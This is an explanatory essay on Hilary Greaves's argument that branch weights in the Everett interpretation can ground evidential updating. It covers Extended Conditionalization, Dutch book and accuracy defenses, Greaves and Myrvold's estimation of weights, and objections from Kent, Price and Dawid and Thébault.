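# Greaves's "On the Everettian Epistemic Problem": updating on evidence when every outcome occurs

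## Why is it hard to say what counts as evidence if every outcome occurs?

Much of the evidence for quantum mechanics is statistical. Experimenters prepare many particles in the same way, measure each one, and compare how often they get each result with the probability that the theory assigns to it. But according to the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett III proposed in the mid-1950s, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of reality. It is therefore unclear why the results on our branch should count as evidence for or against anything.

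In *On the Everettian epistemic problem* (2007), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that the ordinary statistics support the theory after all. She started from the claim that, when making decisions, a rational person should care about her future branches in proportion to weights that the theory supplies. If that is right, Greaves argued, the same weights should govern what that person learns from experiments.

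### One measurement

Take a particle whose spin, a kind of intrinsic rotation, comes out either "up" or "down" when someone measures it along a given direction. Before the measurement the particle is in a superposition, which physicists write as a sum of an up part and a down part, each multiplied by a number, its amplitude. Suppose the state is

$$\sqrt{0.9}\,|\text{up}\rangle+\sqrt{0.1}\,|\text{down}\rangle .$$

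The Born rule turns amplitudes into probabilities by squaring their sizes, so up gets 0.9 and down gets 0.1. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) call the rule the main connection between the theory's mathematics and experimental results, and note that in some cases its consequences hold to 13 decimal places.

In stochastic quantum mechanics, a one-world version of the theory, only one result happens, and the chance of up is 0.9. In Everettian quantum mechanics, both results happen. Its equation of motion, the Schrödinger equation, carries the superposition from the particle to the apparatus and then to whoever reads it. If Alice does the measuring, the final state has one part in which the pointer reads "up" and Alice sees "up", and another in which the pointer reads "down" and Alice sees "down". The two parts soon stop interfering noticeably with each other, a process called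 decoherence, and each then behaves like an ordinary world, or branch. A branch's weight is the squared size of its amplitude, so the up branch has weight 0.9 and the down branch has weight 0.1.

The weights equal the chances exactly, but 0.9 can no longer be the chance that one thing happens instead of another, since both happen. Being positive and summing to one isn't enough to make the weights probabilities. Greaves points out that areas on the surface of her desk also obey the axioms of probability, but she sees little use in talking about "the probability of the inkblot". Adlam and Barandes make a similar point with a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. That 43% is a fraction that becomes a probability only once somebody draws a marble at random, and an Everettian universe has no such draw among branches.

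### What frequencies normally do for a theory

Philosophers have a good account of how frequencies support a one-world theory. It begins with credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. As a first approximation, someone with credence 0.7 in rain will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. The philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle ties credence to chance: if you know that the chance of an event is 0.9, and have no inside information about how it turned out, your credence in it should be 0.9. When evidence *E* comes in, a rational agent conditionalizes, which means that her new credence in a theory *T* equals her old credence in *T* given *E*:

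$$Cr_{\text{new}}(T)=Cr(T\mid E)=\frac{Cr(E\mid T)\,Cr(T)}{Cr(E)} .$$

Suppose Alice splits her credence equally between stochastic quantum mechanics, which assigns the outcome "up" a chance of 0.9, and a rival theory that assigns it 0.5. She measures ten particles and nine come out up. The chance of that result is about 0.387 on stochastic quantum mechanics and about 0.0098 on the rival, so her credence in stochastic quantum mechanics rises from 0.5 to about 0.975. If only five had come out up, the chances would have been about 0.0015 and 0.246, and her credence would have dropped below 0.01. In *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, Eleanor March gives the general result that, over many trials, an agent who has not ruled hypotheses out in advance will concentrate her credence on chances close to the frequency she observes.

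Now suppose Alice considers Everettian quantum mechanics instead. Ten measurements have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sequences of results, and every sequence, including ten downs, occurs on some branch. Alice has to decide what to put into the formula in place of 0.387. If she puts in 1 because nine ups were bound to occur somewhere, she has to put in 1 for every other result too, and she will confirm the theory "come what may", as March puts it. If she puts in no number, the experiment has no bearing on the theory.

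The obvious approach is to use the branches' weights. Of the 1,024 sequences, 638 have five ups or fewer, but their combined weight is only about 0.0016. As the number of measurements grows, the total weight of the branches with misleading statistics shrinks exponentially. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, considers this result necessary but not sufficient for reading weights as probabilities, because the misleading branches still exist. He doesn't find their existence especially embarrassing, since freak runs of results also happen somewhere in a large enough one-world universe, and the people who see them are simply unlucky.

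That seems a fair reply to anyone who objects to the mere existence of misled observers, but it gives Alice no reason to assume that she isn't one of them. It would give her a reason only if low weight already meant something like "not to be expected", which is what's in dispute.

### The Practical Problem and the Epistemic Problem

To clarify the dispute, Greaves imagines deleting the weights from Everettian quantum mechanics but keeping the branches. She says two questions would then become unanswerable.

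The **Practical Problem** is how to act. Suppose Alice must choose between a disaster on the up branch and a disaster on the down branch. Whichever she picks, one branch will have a disaster and the other won't, so it is unclear what grounds she could have for choosing. The **Epistemic Problem** is how our data can justify believing the theory. The theory predicted that our data would occur on some branch, but it predicted the same of every other string of results.

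Greaves then observes that a one-world theory without chances would face both problems. If Alice knows only that up and down are both possible, she still can't decide where to put the disaster. And if the theory says only that every sequence of results is possible, no sequence she sees can support it much. Chances solve both problems for the ordinary theorist. She puts the disaster on the result with chance 0.1, and she counts a result in a theory's favor when the theory gave it a high chance (roughly speaking; the conditionalization formula is the careful version). So the multiplicity of worlds does not by itself cause the trouble. Everettians have branch weights equal to the ordinary theory's chances, but they still need to explain why weights over coexisting branches should guide decisions and the assessment of evidence as chances do when only one alternative is real.

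The Epistemic Problem is also narrower than it may sound. Greaves wants the data to support Everettian quantum mechanics just as well as they support stochastic quantum mechanics, not to favor many worlds over one-world versions of the theory.

### Caring about several futures

Greaves had already addressed the Practical Problem in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003, published in 2004), which built on the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of survival. For Parfit, what matters in survival is that someone in the future will have the right mental and causal connections to you now. After the spin measurement, two people will have those connections to Alice, so whatever reason she ordinarily has to care about her future is a reason to care about both of them.

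The trouble is that their interests can conflict. In Greaves's example, an agent about to measure a spin can sign a form. If she signs, her spin-up successor has to eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, nobody eats anything. Knowing that she should care about both successors doesn't settle whether to sign; she also needs a rate of exchange between them. Score the olives −1, the chocolate +1 and going without 0. If she gives 0.9 of her concern to the spin-up successor and 0.1 to the other, signing is worth

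$$0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times(+1)=-0.8 ,$$

and she should leave the form alone. Swap the weights and she should sign. These shares of concern, which sum to one, are her caring measure. It enters the arithmetic exactly as a probability would, yet it doesn't express doubt about anything. Alice can know that both meals are coming.

But why 0.9 and 0.1? Both successors are equally real, so equal shares look natural. Greaves calls this view Egalitarianism and rejects it, because it requires a count of branches and there is no such count. Decoherence separates branches only approximately, and how finely to divide them is partly a matter of choice. A slightly different division can change the number of up branches wildly while leaving their total weight alone. (The "two branches" of the spin measurement were a convenient simplification.)

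The physicist David Deutsch, in 1999, and the philosopher David Wallace, in a series of later works, tried to prove what the shares must be. The Deutsch–Wallace theorem concerns an agent who accepts Everettian quantum mechanics, knows the state of the system, and whose preferences among bets on measurements obey certain axioms of rationality. Such an agent will choose as if maximizing expected utility, the average value of what happens across her branches, and the measure she uses to take that average must equal the branch weights. In our spin measurement, she must use 0.9 and 0.1. This conclusion is stronger than the one in ordinary decision theory, where consistent preferences imply *some* set of probabilities, but you and I can disagree about the probability of rain without either of us being irrational.

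*Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) describes this as the dominant recent strategy for getting the Born rule out of the many-worlds interpretation, but many people reject it. Greaves herself doubted one of the axioms, which requires an agent not to care how a measurement device works so long as it measures the right thing. Different devices can produce different patterns of branching, and it isn't obvious that an Everettian should be indifferent to that. She preferred to accept caring-by-weight as something close to a basic principle, because nobody had come up with a sensible alternative. Adlam and Barandes go further. They argue that the natural reason to be "rational" in this particular sense is that it makes success more probable, but that this reason already requires a notion of probability. Greaves doesn't try to settle these disputes in the 2007 paper. She grants the Deutsch–Wallace result,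 at least for the sake of argument, and asks whether it would be enough.

### Can Alice wonder what she will see?

Decision theory is normally for people who don't know what will happen, but Alice seems to know. Saunders argued in 1998 that she can still be uncertain, because she should expect to see one result or the other without knowing which. He reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. She shouldn't expect to see nothing, since having two successors is hardly the same as dying, and she shouldn't expect to see both results together, since nobody will have that experience.

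Greaves replied in the earlier paper that you can be uncertain only if there is a fact you don't know. Alice will see up and she will also see down, and there is no further fact about which of these is "really" her future. Alice should feel certain that asking which one she will see is a bad question, like asking exactly where an electron is when its quantum state contains no exact position.

Nobody in this dispute denies that Alice can be uncertain after the measurement. There are then two Alices, and if they keep their eyes shut, each may know everything about the universe as a whole and still not know which branch she is on. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. Saunders still defends uncertainty *before* the branching as well. If a person is an entire history, including its future, Alice can't tell beforehand which history is hers.

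By 2007 Greaves had at least softened her view. She now described a choice between two ways of talking. If up occurs on some branch, we can say either that up *might* happen or that it *will*. Wallace had defended the "might" way of talking, and a closely related argument had persuaded her that it was legitimate, but she denied that the choice matters much. Supporters and critics of the many-worlds interpretation had mostly agreed that it is defensible only if talk of uncertainty before branching makes sense. The philosopher David Baker, for example, had asked how experiments could confirm or disconfirm "predictions" about how much to care.

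Greaves argues that if decision theory solves the Practical Problem in the way Deutsch and Wallace propose, then a solution to the Epistemic Problem follows, even for someone who insists that every outcome will happen. Accepting this conditional doesn't require accepting the Deutsch–Wallace theorem. But if Greaves is right, anyone who does accept the theorem can't complain that it leaves us with no evidence for quantum mechanics. Tappenden (2009), in *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse*, agreed with her only in part. He accepted that uncertainty before a measurement may not matter to whether the theory is acceptable, but held that the possibility of uncertainty afterwards, before anyone looks at the result, is essential to confirmation.

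In her earlier paper, Greaves offered the conditional as a conjecture, supported by a short argument about bets. Wallace then objected that her reasoning seemed to assume a branching universe, which would be little help to someone still deciding whether to believe in one. So in the 2007 paper, Greaves had to show how a person should respond to evidence when she divides her credence between many-worlds and one-world theories. Greaves proposed a rule for this called Extended Conditionalization.

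## What updating rule does Greaves propose, and how does she defend it?

Suppose Alice gives each of four theories a credence of 1/4. Two are the stochastic and Everettian versions of quantum mechanics. The other two are rivals to quantum mechanics, one with a single world and one with a branching universe. She is about to measure the spin from the earlier example. Both versions of quantum mechanics give up 0.9 and down 0.1, as chances in the stochastic version and as branch weights in the Everettian one. Both rivals give each result 0.5. The four theories come from Greaves, who calls the results E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub>, and the numbers are only for illustration. What should Alice believe once she has looked at the pointer?

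### Counting every outcome as certain

To conditionalize on up, Alice needs, for each theory, a prior credence that the theory is true and the result is up. This is straightforward for the one-world theories: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for stochastic quantum mechanics and 0.125 for its rival. If Everettian quantum mechanics is true, up is bound to occur on some branch, so the obvious number to use is the full 0.25, and the same goes for the branching rival. Greaves calls the resulting rule Naive Conditionalization.

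The four entries for up add to 0.85, so after seeing up Alice's credence in Everettian quantum mechanics is 0.25/0.85, or about 0.294. The entries for down add to 0.65, so after seeing down it is 0.25/0.65, or about 0.385. Her credence rises either way, and it rises more after down, the result that quantum mechanics makes unlikely. Her credence in the branching rival rises by the same amount, so she never learns anything about the weights. If she measures ten particles and gets nine ups, as stochastic quantum mechanics would lead her to expect, her credence in stochastic quantum mechanics falls from 0.25 to about 0.02, and the two branching theories share about 0.98.

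Greaves considers this a reductio of the naive rule. She adds that the problem affects anyone who gives a branching theory any credence, not only people who favor the many-worlds interpretation. They all need an account of how evidence bears on every theory they are considering, and the naive rule eventually shifts their credence from one-world theories to branching ones, whatever the experimental results.

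Price (2018), in *Probability in the Everett World*, thinks the naive rule has more merit. He imagines an experimenter who tosses a fair coin and then puts Beauty to sleep from Sunday evening to Saturday morning. If the coin lands heads, the experimenter wakes her on one randomly chosen day from Monday to Friday. If it lands tails, the experimenter wakes her on all five days, and a drug makes her forget each earlier waking. Beauty wakes and learns that it's Thursday. Tails may now seem five times as likely as heads, since a Thursday waking was certain on tails and had only a 1/5 chance on heads.

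The next case replaces tails with a quantum measurement that has five equally weighted outcomes, one for each day. The subject wakes only once on each branch, but some branch is certain to contain a Thursday waking. If Beauty was entitled to count that as certain, he seems entitled to do so too, and the naive rule also counts it as certain. Greaves's own rule, described below, gives even odds, because Thursday has weight 1/5 in one group and chance 1/5 in the other. Price provisionally concludes that the naive rule may well be correct and that its absurd results count against Everettian quantum mechanics instead. He doesn't think Everettians should welcome such easy confirmation, because it has nothing to do with the weights.

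The right answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem is disputed, so the analogy can't settle much. But Price seems right that the absurdity alone doesn't show where the fault lies. Someone who already doubts that experiments can test a branching theory will think the naive rule reveals a problem with the theory, so Greaves needs a positive argument for using a different rule.

### Adding up over histories

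Greaves starts her alternative with how Alice bets. In the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, and its expected utility is a sum over those states. When there is only one world, the states are the things the agent is uncertain about.

Before the measurement, Alice is uncertain among six possibilities: stochastic quantum mechanics with up, the same theory with down, the one-world rival with up, the rival with down, Everettian quantum mechanics, and the branching rival. A *history* is a complete path through a universe that follows one branch at every fork. Each branching theory contributes two histories, so there are eight in total. Should Savage's sum run over the six possibilities or the eight histories?

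If the sum runs over the six, each branching universe contributes one term, and the "consequence" in that term is a bundle, such as olives on the up branch together with chocolate on the down branch. Alice has to assign the bundle a utility, and Savage's theory doesn't require her to use an average weighted by the branches. She could judge the bundle by its worst branch, for instance. If the sum runs over the eight, each branch has its own term and its own share of the total probability, and branch weights can play the same role as chances. Greaves chooses the eight, and writes that if only the other choice is defensible, "the Everett interpretation is sunk."

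An obvious objection is that probabilities are supposed to measure uncertainty, and Alice isn't uncertain whether the up branch or the down branch will exist. Greaves admits that the objection has some force and that a full reply is beyond the scope of her paper, but she argues from two neighboring cases. Suppose Savage was right about agents who consider only one-world theories, and Deutsch and Wallace were right that an agent who is certain of Everettian quantum mechanics should average over future branches. Then it would be strange if an agent who was merely undecided between the two kinds of theory had to go back to the six possibilities. She calls this "hardly a knock-down argument" but assumes it's correct, because she takes doubts about it to be doubts about the Practical Problem.

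That seems reasonable, but the mixed case requires a common scale, which neither pure case does. Alice must value a dollar on every branch of an Everettian universe as much as a dollar in a single world. The argument depends even more on Deutsch and Wallace. If they are wrong about an agent who is certain that the Everett interpretation is true, Greaves has no result to extend to an agent who is uncertain.

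With the histories in place, Greaves defines a quasi-credence *q* over them. For a theory *T* and a result *E*,

$$q(T\wedge E)=\begin{cases}Cr(T)\times Ch_T(E) & \text{if } T \text{ has one world}\\ Cr(T)\times Car_T(E) & \text{if } T \text{ branches}\end{cases}$$

Here *Ch* is the chance the theory assigns to the result, and *Car* is Alice's caring measure, which for Everettian quantum mechanics must equal the branch weight. So Alice's quasi-credence in up is 0.225 + 0.225 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.7, and she will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on up. It is called a quasi-credence because it doesn't measure how strongly she believes that up will occur. Her credence that up will occur on at least one branch is 0.85, the number the naive rule uses.

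Extended Conditionalization is ordinary conditionalization with the quasi-credence put in:

$$Cr_{\text{new}}(T)=q(T\mid E)=\frac{q(T\wedge E)}{q(E)} .$$

After up, Alice's credence in Everettian quantum mechanics is 0.225/0.7, or about 0.321. After down it is 0.025/0.3, or about 0.083.

| Theory | Before | Naive, after up | Naive, after down | Extended, after up | Extended, after down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
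| Stochastic quantum mechanics | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.038 | 0.321 | 0.083 |
| Everettian quantum mechanics | 0.25 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.083 |
| One-world rival | 0.25 | 0.147 | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.417 |
| Branching rival | 0.25 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.179 | 0.417 |

Under the extended rule, confidence in the two versions of quantum mechanics rises and falls together, which is all that Greaves wanted. An up result supports both versions against both rivals, and a down result supports both rivals against both versions.

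This setup also answers Wallace's charge, in *Epistemology Quantized* (2005), that Greaves's earlier argument presupposed a branching universe. Greaves replies that it did not, though she allows that her earlier wording invited the complaint. Alice's credence in Everettian quantum mechanics can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Even if it were one in a million, seeing up would raise it in the same proportion as her credence in the stochastic theory, provided both theories assign up the same number. An agent who assumed the Everettian theory would be useless for studying confirmation, because her credence in it would stay at 1 whatever she saw.

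### A bookmaker who knows Alice's plans

So far this is only arithmetic. Greaves still has to show that a rational agent would use the extended rule.

Greaves treats updating as a decision that Alice can make before the measurement. Alice chooses which credences she will adopt after seeing each possible result. She can't plan one response to "up in a one-world universe" and another to "up on an Everettian branch", because she won't be able to tell which she is seeing. Pettigrew (2019) points out in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* that the standard arguments for conditionalization directly assess such plans or dispositions, and apply only secondarily to what people actually do with their evidence.

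One of those arguments, due to Paul Williams, is that new credences should differ from the old ones as little as the evidence permits, where a formula from information theory measures the difference. Greaves thinks that a version of it works for branching universes, but she doesn't want to rely on it. Williams's principle compares credences over the same set of possibilities, and branching changes the set from six possibilities before the measurement to eight afterwards. To apply the principle, she has to start after the measurement but before Alice looks at the result, when Alice is uncertain which branch she is on. Greaves wants to show that confirmation doesn't depend on that kind of uncertainty. She would also have to assume that Alice's credences at that moment match her earlier quasi-credence, and that is most of what she needs to prove.

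Greaves relies more on a Dutch book, a set of bets that Alice considers fair when each is offered but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose Alice bets by her quasi-credence, as the histories premise requires, but updates naively. Before the measurement, a bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays 100 if Everettian quantum mechanics is true. If the result is down, he will cancel the sale and refund her. Her quasi-credence in the theory given an up result is 0.3214, so she considers 32.14 a fair price and pays it. She then sees up. Her credence in the theory is now only 0.2941, so she considers 29.41 a fair price for the same ticket, and the bookmaker buys it back. She has lost about 2.7 whichever theory is true, because she no longer has the ticket.

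For the other result, he trades in the opposite direction. Before the measurement, he buys the ticket from her for 8.33, and the sale holds only if the result is down. If she sees down, her credence rises to 0.3846 and she will pay 38.46 to get out of the bet, so she loses about 30.1.

The bookmaker can make both opening trades at once. If the world is Everettian, Alice's successor on the up branch is then 2.7 poorer and her successor on the down branch is 30.1 poorer. If there is only one world, Alice loses one amount or the other. She loses in every case because she bets as though the right figure for up were 0.7 but learns as though it were 0.85. Greaves proves in an appendix that the same can happen to anyone who bets by the quasi-credence and updates by any rule except the extended one.

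The Dutch book also works against people who don't update at all. In her earlier paper, Greaves worried that it wouldn't work against someone who considers the result irrelevant and keeps her old credences, but in the 2007 paper she says this was a mistake. Suppose Alice's credence stays at 0.25 whatever she sees. If the result is up, she buys at 32.14 and sells at 25, losing about 7.1, and if it is down, she sells at 8.33 and buys at 25, losing about 16.7. The correction matters because refusing to update is probably the most natural response to a theory on which everything happens. Price describes an agent who sees heads, infers that tails occurred on the other branch, and concludes that the universe as a whole is exactly as he expected. He doesn't update, so if he weighs branches when he bets, a bookmaker can guarantee him a loss too.

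But *does* he weigh branches when he bets? Price also objects that the argument can't begin unless the agent has betting odds for branches, and that a skeptic who sees no reason to prefer one set of weights to another may not have any. This is correct, I think it is fair to say, and harmless to the conditional claim that Greaves is defending, since the conditional starts by granting Alice her odds. It does rule out a more ambitious use of the argument. Nobody can appeal to the experimental success of Everettian quantum mechanics to show that its weights deserve our concern, because the concern had to come first. (Adlam and Barandes doubt, besides, that bets in such a universe could guarantee a loss on every branch.)

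The Dutch book argument also has to explain what losing money has to do with believing the wrong thing. Greaves notes that nobody could settle bets on which theory is true "unless there happens to be a trusted god around", and that Alice could protect herself by keeping her plans secret or refusing to gamble. She concludes that if a Dutch book shows anything, it shows that the agent's attitudes are somehow incoherent, in which case it doesn't matter that the bets couldn't be run. Several philosophers object that a Dutch book shows only that certain ways of updating would be imprudent in peculiar circumstances, and that a person can be imprudent without believing anything irrational. Greaves leaves this dispute open and looks for an argument that doesn't involve money.

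### Accuracy in place of money

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, had already defended conditionalization for the ordinary case. They give an agent an epistemic utility, which depends on her credences and on how the world is, and prove that under certain conditions conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes its expected value. A simple way to score credences is to penalize the square of their distance from the truth. Someone with credence 0.3 in a theory gets a penalty of 0.49 if the theory is true and 0.09 if it is false. This score is "strictly proper", meaning that whatever probabilities you have, you expect them to score better than any others. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, explains that the argument needs this condition.

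Greaves extends the argument to branching universes by averaging with the quasi-credence, as she did for bets. The one-world argument was that conditionalizing will probably lead you to good beliefs, and the branching version is that the extended rule will tend to produce good beliefs on the branches you care most about.

In Alice's example, the squared penalty for her credence in Everettian quantum mechanics, averaged over the eight histories, is about 0.176 if she plans to use the extended rule, about 0.188 if she plans to stay at 0.25 whatever happens, and about 0.203 if she plans to update naively. So by the standard she uses for every other decision, she would do better to ignore the experiment than to learn from it naively. Most of the naive rule's extra penalty comes from the down branch, where that rule raises her credence to 0.385 and the extended rule lowers it to 0.083.

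Schoenfield shows that the theorem behind this holds only if the things the agent might learn are mutually exclusive and cover all the possibilities, and she is certain that whatever she learns will be true. When these conditions fail, the most accurate policy is to conditionalize on the fact that she learned a proposition, not on the proposition itself. Reading a pointer with two clearly marked positions would ordinarily satisfy both conditions, but in a branching universe it does so only if what Alice learns is "up happened on my branch". "Up happened somewhere" and "down happened somewhere" can both be true, which is why the naive figures of 0.85 and 0.65 add to more than 1. The accuracy argument therefore avoids the complaint about money but still depends on the histories premise.

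It also takes the weights as given. Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, uses accuracy to support a version of branch counting, which conflicts with the Born rule. Accuracy can support different rules because an average over branches depends on the share given to each branch. If Alice divided her concern equally between the up branch and the down branch, the same reasoning would require her, on seeing up, to *lower* her credence in Everettian quantum mechanics from 0.25 to about 0.21.

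## What did Greaves and Myrvold add, and can branch weights be tested?

In the example with four theories, each theory came with its own numbers, and Alice only had to decide which theory to believe. Experimenters often have to estimate the numbers themselves. Alice might have a source that emits particles one after another in the same unknown state. In a one-world universe, she would measure a hundred of them and use the frequency of ups to estimate the chance of up. Can she estimate a branch weight in the same way?

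Greaves worked on this question with the philosopher Wayne Myrvold, and they gave a pair of talks about it in September 2007. Myrvold argued in *The Everettian Evidential Problem* (2007) that Everettians have to go beyond Deutsch and Wallace's approach to explain how statistics support their theory. Greaves proposed in *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem* (2007) to "piggy-back" on the decision theory of Savage and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which assumes no particular physics. Their joint paper, *Everett and evidence* (2008, published in a book in 2010), keeps the requirement Wallace had pressed on Greaves, that an account of the evidence must not presuppose a branching universe.

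Alice still conditionalizes her quasi-credence, but she is now also uncertain about the weights. March describes a branching counterpart of the Principal Principle: if Alice supposes that a result occurs on branches with total weight *p*, her quasi-credence in it should be *p*.

### Estimating a weight

Suppose Alice has no idea what the weight of up is and spreads her quasi-credence evenly over all values from 0 to 1. For the first two measurements, her quasi-credence is then 1/3 for up–up, 1/6 for up–down, 1/6 for down–up and 1/3 for down–down. Because the two mixed sequences have equal quasi-credence, she would pay as much for a ticket that pays on up–down branches as for one that pays on down–up branches. If her quasi-credence in any sequence of a given length depends only on the number of ups and not their order, the measurements are *exchangeable* for her.

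Exchangeable results don't have to be independent, so Alice can learn from earlier results about later ones. Her quasi-credence in up is 1/2 before the first measurement, but once she has seen one up, her quasi-credence in another is (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3.

De Finetti proved a theorem about such cases. Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, states it for an endless series of coin flips: if your probabilities are exchangeable, they are a mixture of the probabilities you would have if the flips were independent and the coin had some fixed bias. In other words, you can reason as though the coin had a bias that you don't know. For Alice, the unknown bias becomes an unknown weight *w*. If *f*(*w*) describes how she spreads her quasi-credence over the possible weights, her quasi-credence in any particular sequence with *M* ups in *N* measurements is

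$$q(\text{sequence})=\int_0^1 w^{M}(1-w)^{N-M}f(w)\,dw ,$$

and after seeing that sequence she should update to

$$f_{\text{new}}(w)=\frac{w^{M}(1-w)^{N-M}f(w)}{q(\text{sequence})} .$$

As *N* grows, the new distribution peaks more sharply around the observed frequency, *M*/*N*. If Alice starts with an even spread and sees 70 ups in 100 measurements, her new distribution has a mean of 71/102, or about 0.696, and a standard deviation of about 0.045. With 700 ups in 1,000 measurements, the mean is about 0.700 and the standard deviation about 0.014. The calculation is the same whether *w* is a chance or a branch weight, so Alice doesn't need to know which kind of universe she lives in to do it.

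The result depends on her starting point. If she is certain that the weight is 0.5, the sequence is exchangeable for her, but she will never learn anything from it. If she suspects that the source drifts over time, the order of the results matters to her, so the sequence isn't exchangeable.

Adlam and Barandes doubt that anyone in a many-worlds universe could learn the Born rule from experience. They argue that induction requires some assumption that nature is uniform, but in such a universe almost any pattern occurs on some branch. On some branches, for instance, a source gives 70% ups for a hundred measurements and only downs after that. We could add an axiom that *we* are on a suitably uniform branch, but they consider this essentially the same as assuming the Born rule.

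In Greaves and Myrvold's account, exchangeability and an open-minded starting point replace the uniformity assumption. These conditions are much weaker than the Born rule, since Alice can begin with no idea what the weights are. But they describe how Alice values her future branches, not what will happen on them, and she knows she will have successors for whom the pattern breaks down. The convergence result can't give her a reason to care less about those successors, because caring less about them is already part of her starting attitudes.

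### Successors who get the wrong answer

Suppose the weight of up really is 0.7. Some of Alice's successors will still see only 30 ups in 100 measurements. They will follow the rule correctly and do the same calculation, but they will badly underestimate the weight, at about 0.304, and have a credence of only about 0.00003 that it is above one half.

This can also happen if there is only one world. If the *chance* of up is 0.7, a run with 30 or fewer ups has a chance of about 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, which is also the combined weight of the branches with such runs. So Greaves and Myrvold can say that their method fails only where the ordinary one does. But like Saunders's reply about freak runs, this comparison reassures Alice only if weights matter.

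### Kent's multiverses

In *One world versus many*, the physicist Kent (2013) constructed several imaginary universes to show that they might not. Each has a machine with a red button and a paper tape. Pressing the button deletes the universe and creates successors that are just like it, except that the machine has written a 0 on the tape in some and a 1 in others. The inhabitants know roughly how this works and bet on the next number.

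In the "weightless multiverse" there are no branch weights, not even equal ones, but the inhabitants are convinced that the two results have fixed, unknown weights. They use Greaves and Myrvold's method to estimate them. After 100 presses, those who have seen 70 zeros estimate the weight of 0 at about 0.7, and those who have seen 30 estimate it at about 0.3. Each group knows that the other exists, but calculates from its own estimate that branches like the other group's have almost no weight and so can't count for much as evidence. Everyone therefore wrongly concludes that the data have confirmed their theory.

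Greaves and Myrvold can reply that the inhabitants ruled out the truth before they began, and that no method of updating can correct that. A person in a single lawless universe who was convinced that there were chances would also find some. Kent discusses this case and admits it is hard to say exactly what this person gets wrong. But he thinks the two cases differ, because the one-world observer's theory at least fits all the relevant data in the universe, whereas the inhabitants of the multiverse know that other branches contain data their theory doesn't fit.

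The reply seems right about the inhabitants' dogmatism, but being open-minded wouldn't help them much. A weightless theory assigns no number to any sequence of results, so they couldn't apply the formula to it. Frequencies can help someone choose between different weights but can't show that there are any.

De Finetti would not have been troubled by this, since he thought that we could do without objective chances. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* gives the example of a doctor who says that a treatment has a 60% chance of success. On de Finetti's view, she is expressing exchangeable beliefs about her patients rather than describing a physical property of the treatment. Such beliefs work mathematically as if there were an unknown chance. Greaves and Myrvold word their conclusion similarly, writing that the agent "will act as if she believes that there are physical branch weights"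 (quoted in Dawid and Thébault (2014), *Against the empirical viability of the Deutsch–Wallace–Everett approach to quantum mechanics*). That is enough for betting, but an Everettian also wants the data to support a particular physical theory, in which the weights are squared amplitudes.

Kent's "decorative weight multiverse" is about this further step. In it, the beings who run the machine write a number in the sky of each new universe, *p* if the tape shows 0 and 1 − *p* if it shows 1. The numbers have no effect on anything, and the inhabitants have no reason to care about them. Greaves and Myrvold can reply that their account covers only weights that guide a rational agent's concern, which excludes the numbers in the sky. But someone would then have to show that squared amplitudes do guide a rational agent's concern.

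Two more hypothetical universes illustrate the difference between caring about branches and having evidence about their weights. In the "replicating multiverse", each press creates three universes with a 0 and one with a 1, but the inhabitants can't tell the three apart and count them as one branch. After many presses, zeros make up about three quarters of the tape in almost all the universes, so most inhabitants arrive at weights of 3/4 for 0 and 1/4 for 1, which match the proportions of copies. Kent thinks one could perhaps defend their reasoning if each copy is equally important and an inhabitant is equally likely to be in any of them.

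In the "qualia enhancing multiverse", each press creates one universe of each kind, but everyone in the 0 universe feels everything three times as intensely, without noticing the change. Successors who see a 0 arguably deserve three times the concern, so the weights for caring are again 3/4 and 1/4. After 100 presses, the branches with at least 70 zeros have about 90% of the total weight by this measure but make up only about 0.004% of the universes. Most inhabitants see about 50 zeros and estimate the weights at about one half each. Kent concludes that a "caring measure" need not be an "explanatory counting measure", which he thinks confirmation requires. He also doesn't think Everettians can simply postulate an explanatory counting measure, which he compares to adding a principle to a theory that only people who agree with its inventor matter when others test it.

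One could object that the tripled feelings change the value of the payoffs, not the weights of the branches. Kent anticipates this and says that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary, since you can always redescribe a weightier branch as one with larger utilities. But Savage's method gives some grounds for choosing, because it separates probability from utility by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state, and that assumption fails here. So Greaves and Myrvold can fairly reject this example. Kent's distinction still holds, however, and they still need an argument that Alice should use the same measure for learning as for caring.

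Kent also questions the caring measure. Greaves and Myrvold derive it from postulates about rational preferences between bets, and he describes people who violate them. One judges every bet by her worst-off successor, so she would refuse a million dollars on all her other branches if it cost her a dollar on a branch of weight one in a trillion. Another cares mainly about her best-off successor, who will really exist rather than being merely possible. A third imagines her successors voting on the bets, so she can prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Kent finds all of these policies coherent and thinks the postulates merely express a taste for averaging. If the postulates are optional, he adds, people with other, equally reasonable attitudes might take the same data to confirm incompatible theories.

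That is a serious objection to Greaves and Myrvold's postulates, though not to Greaves's earlier conditional claim.

### Could any data count against the theory?

Dawid and Thébault are willing to grant Deutsch and Wallace their axioms, but they ask whether results that would have refuted ordinary quantum mechanics would also have refuted the Everettian version. They argue that any adequate replacement for a theory must pass this test. Otherwise, we could replace Newton's mechanics with the view that objects move without following any laws, which no observed motion could contradict.

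If experiments had repeatedly produced frequencies far from the Born rule's predictions, physicists would eventually have given up ordinary quantum mechanics. But according to Dawid and Thébault, someone who relied on the Deutsch–Wallace theorem would have had no reason to give up the Everettian version, because such frequencies were bound to occur on some branches. She also could not have blamed the theorem, which rests on principles of rationality, not observation.

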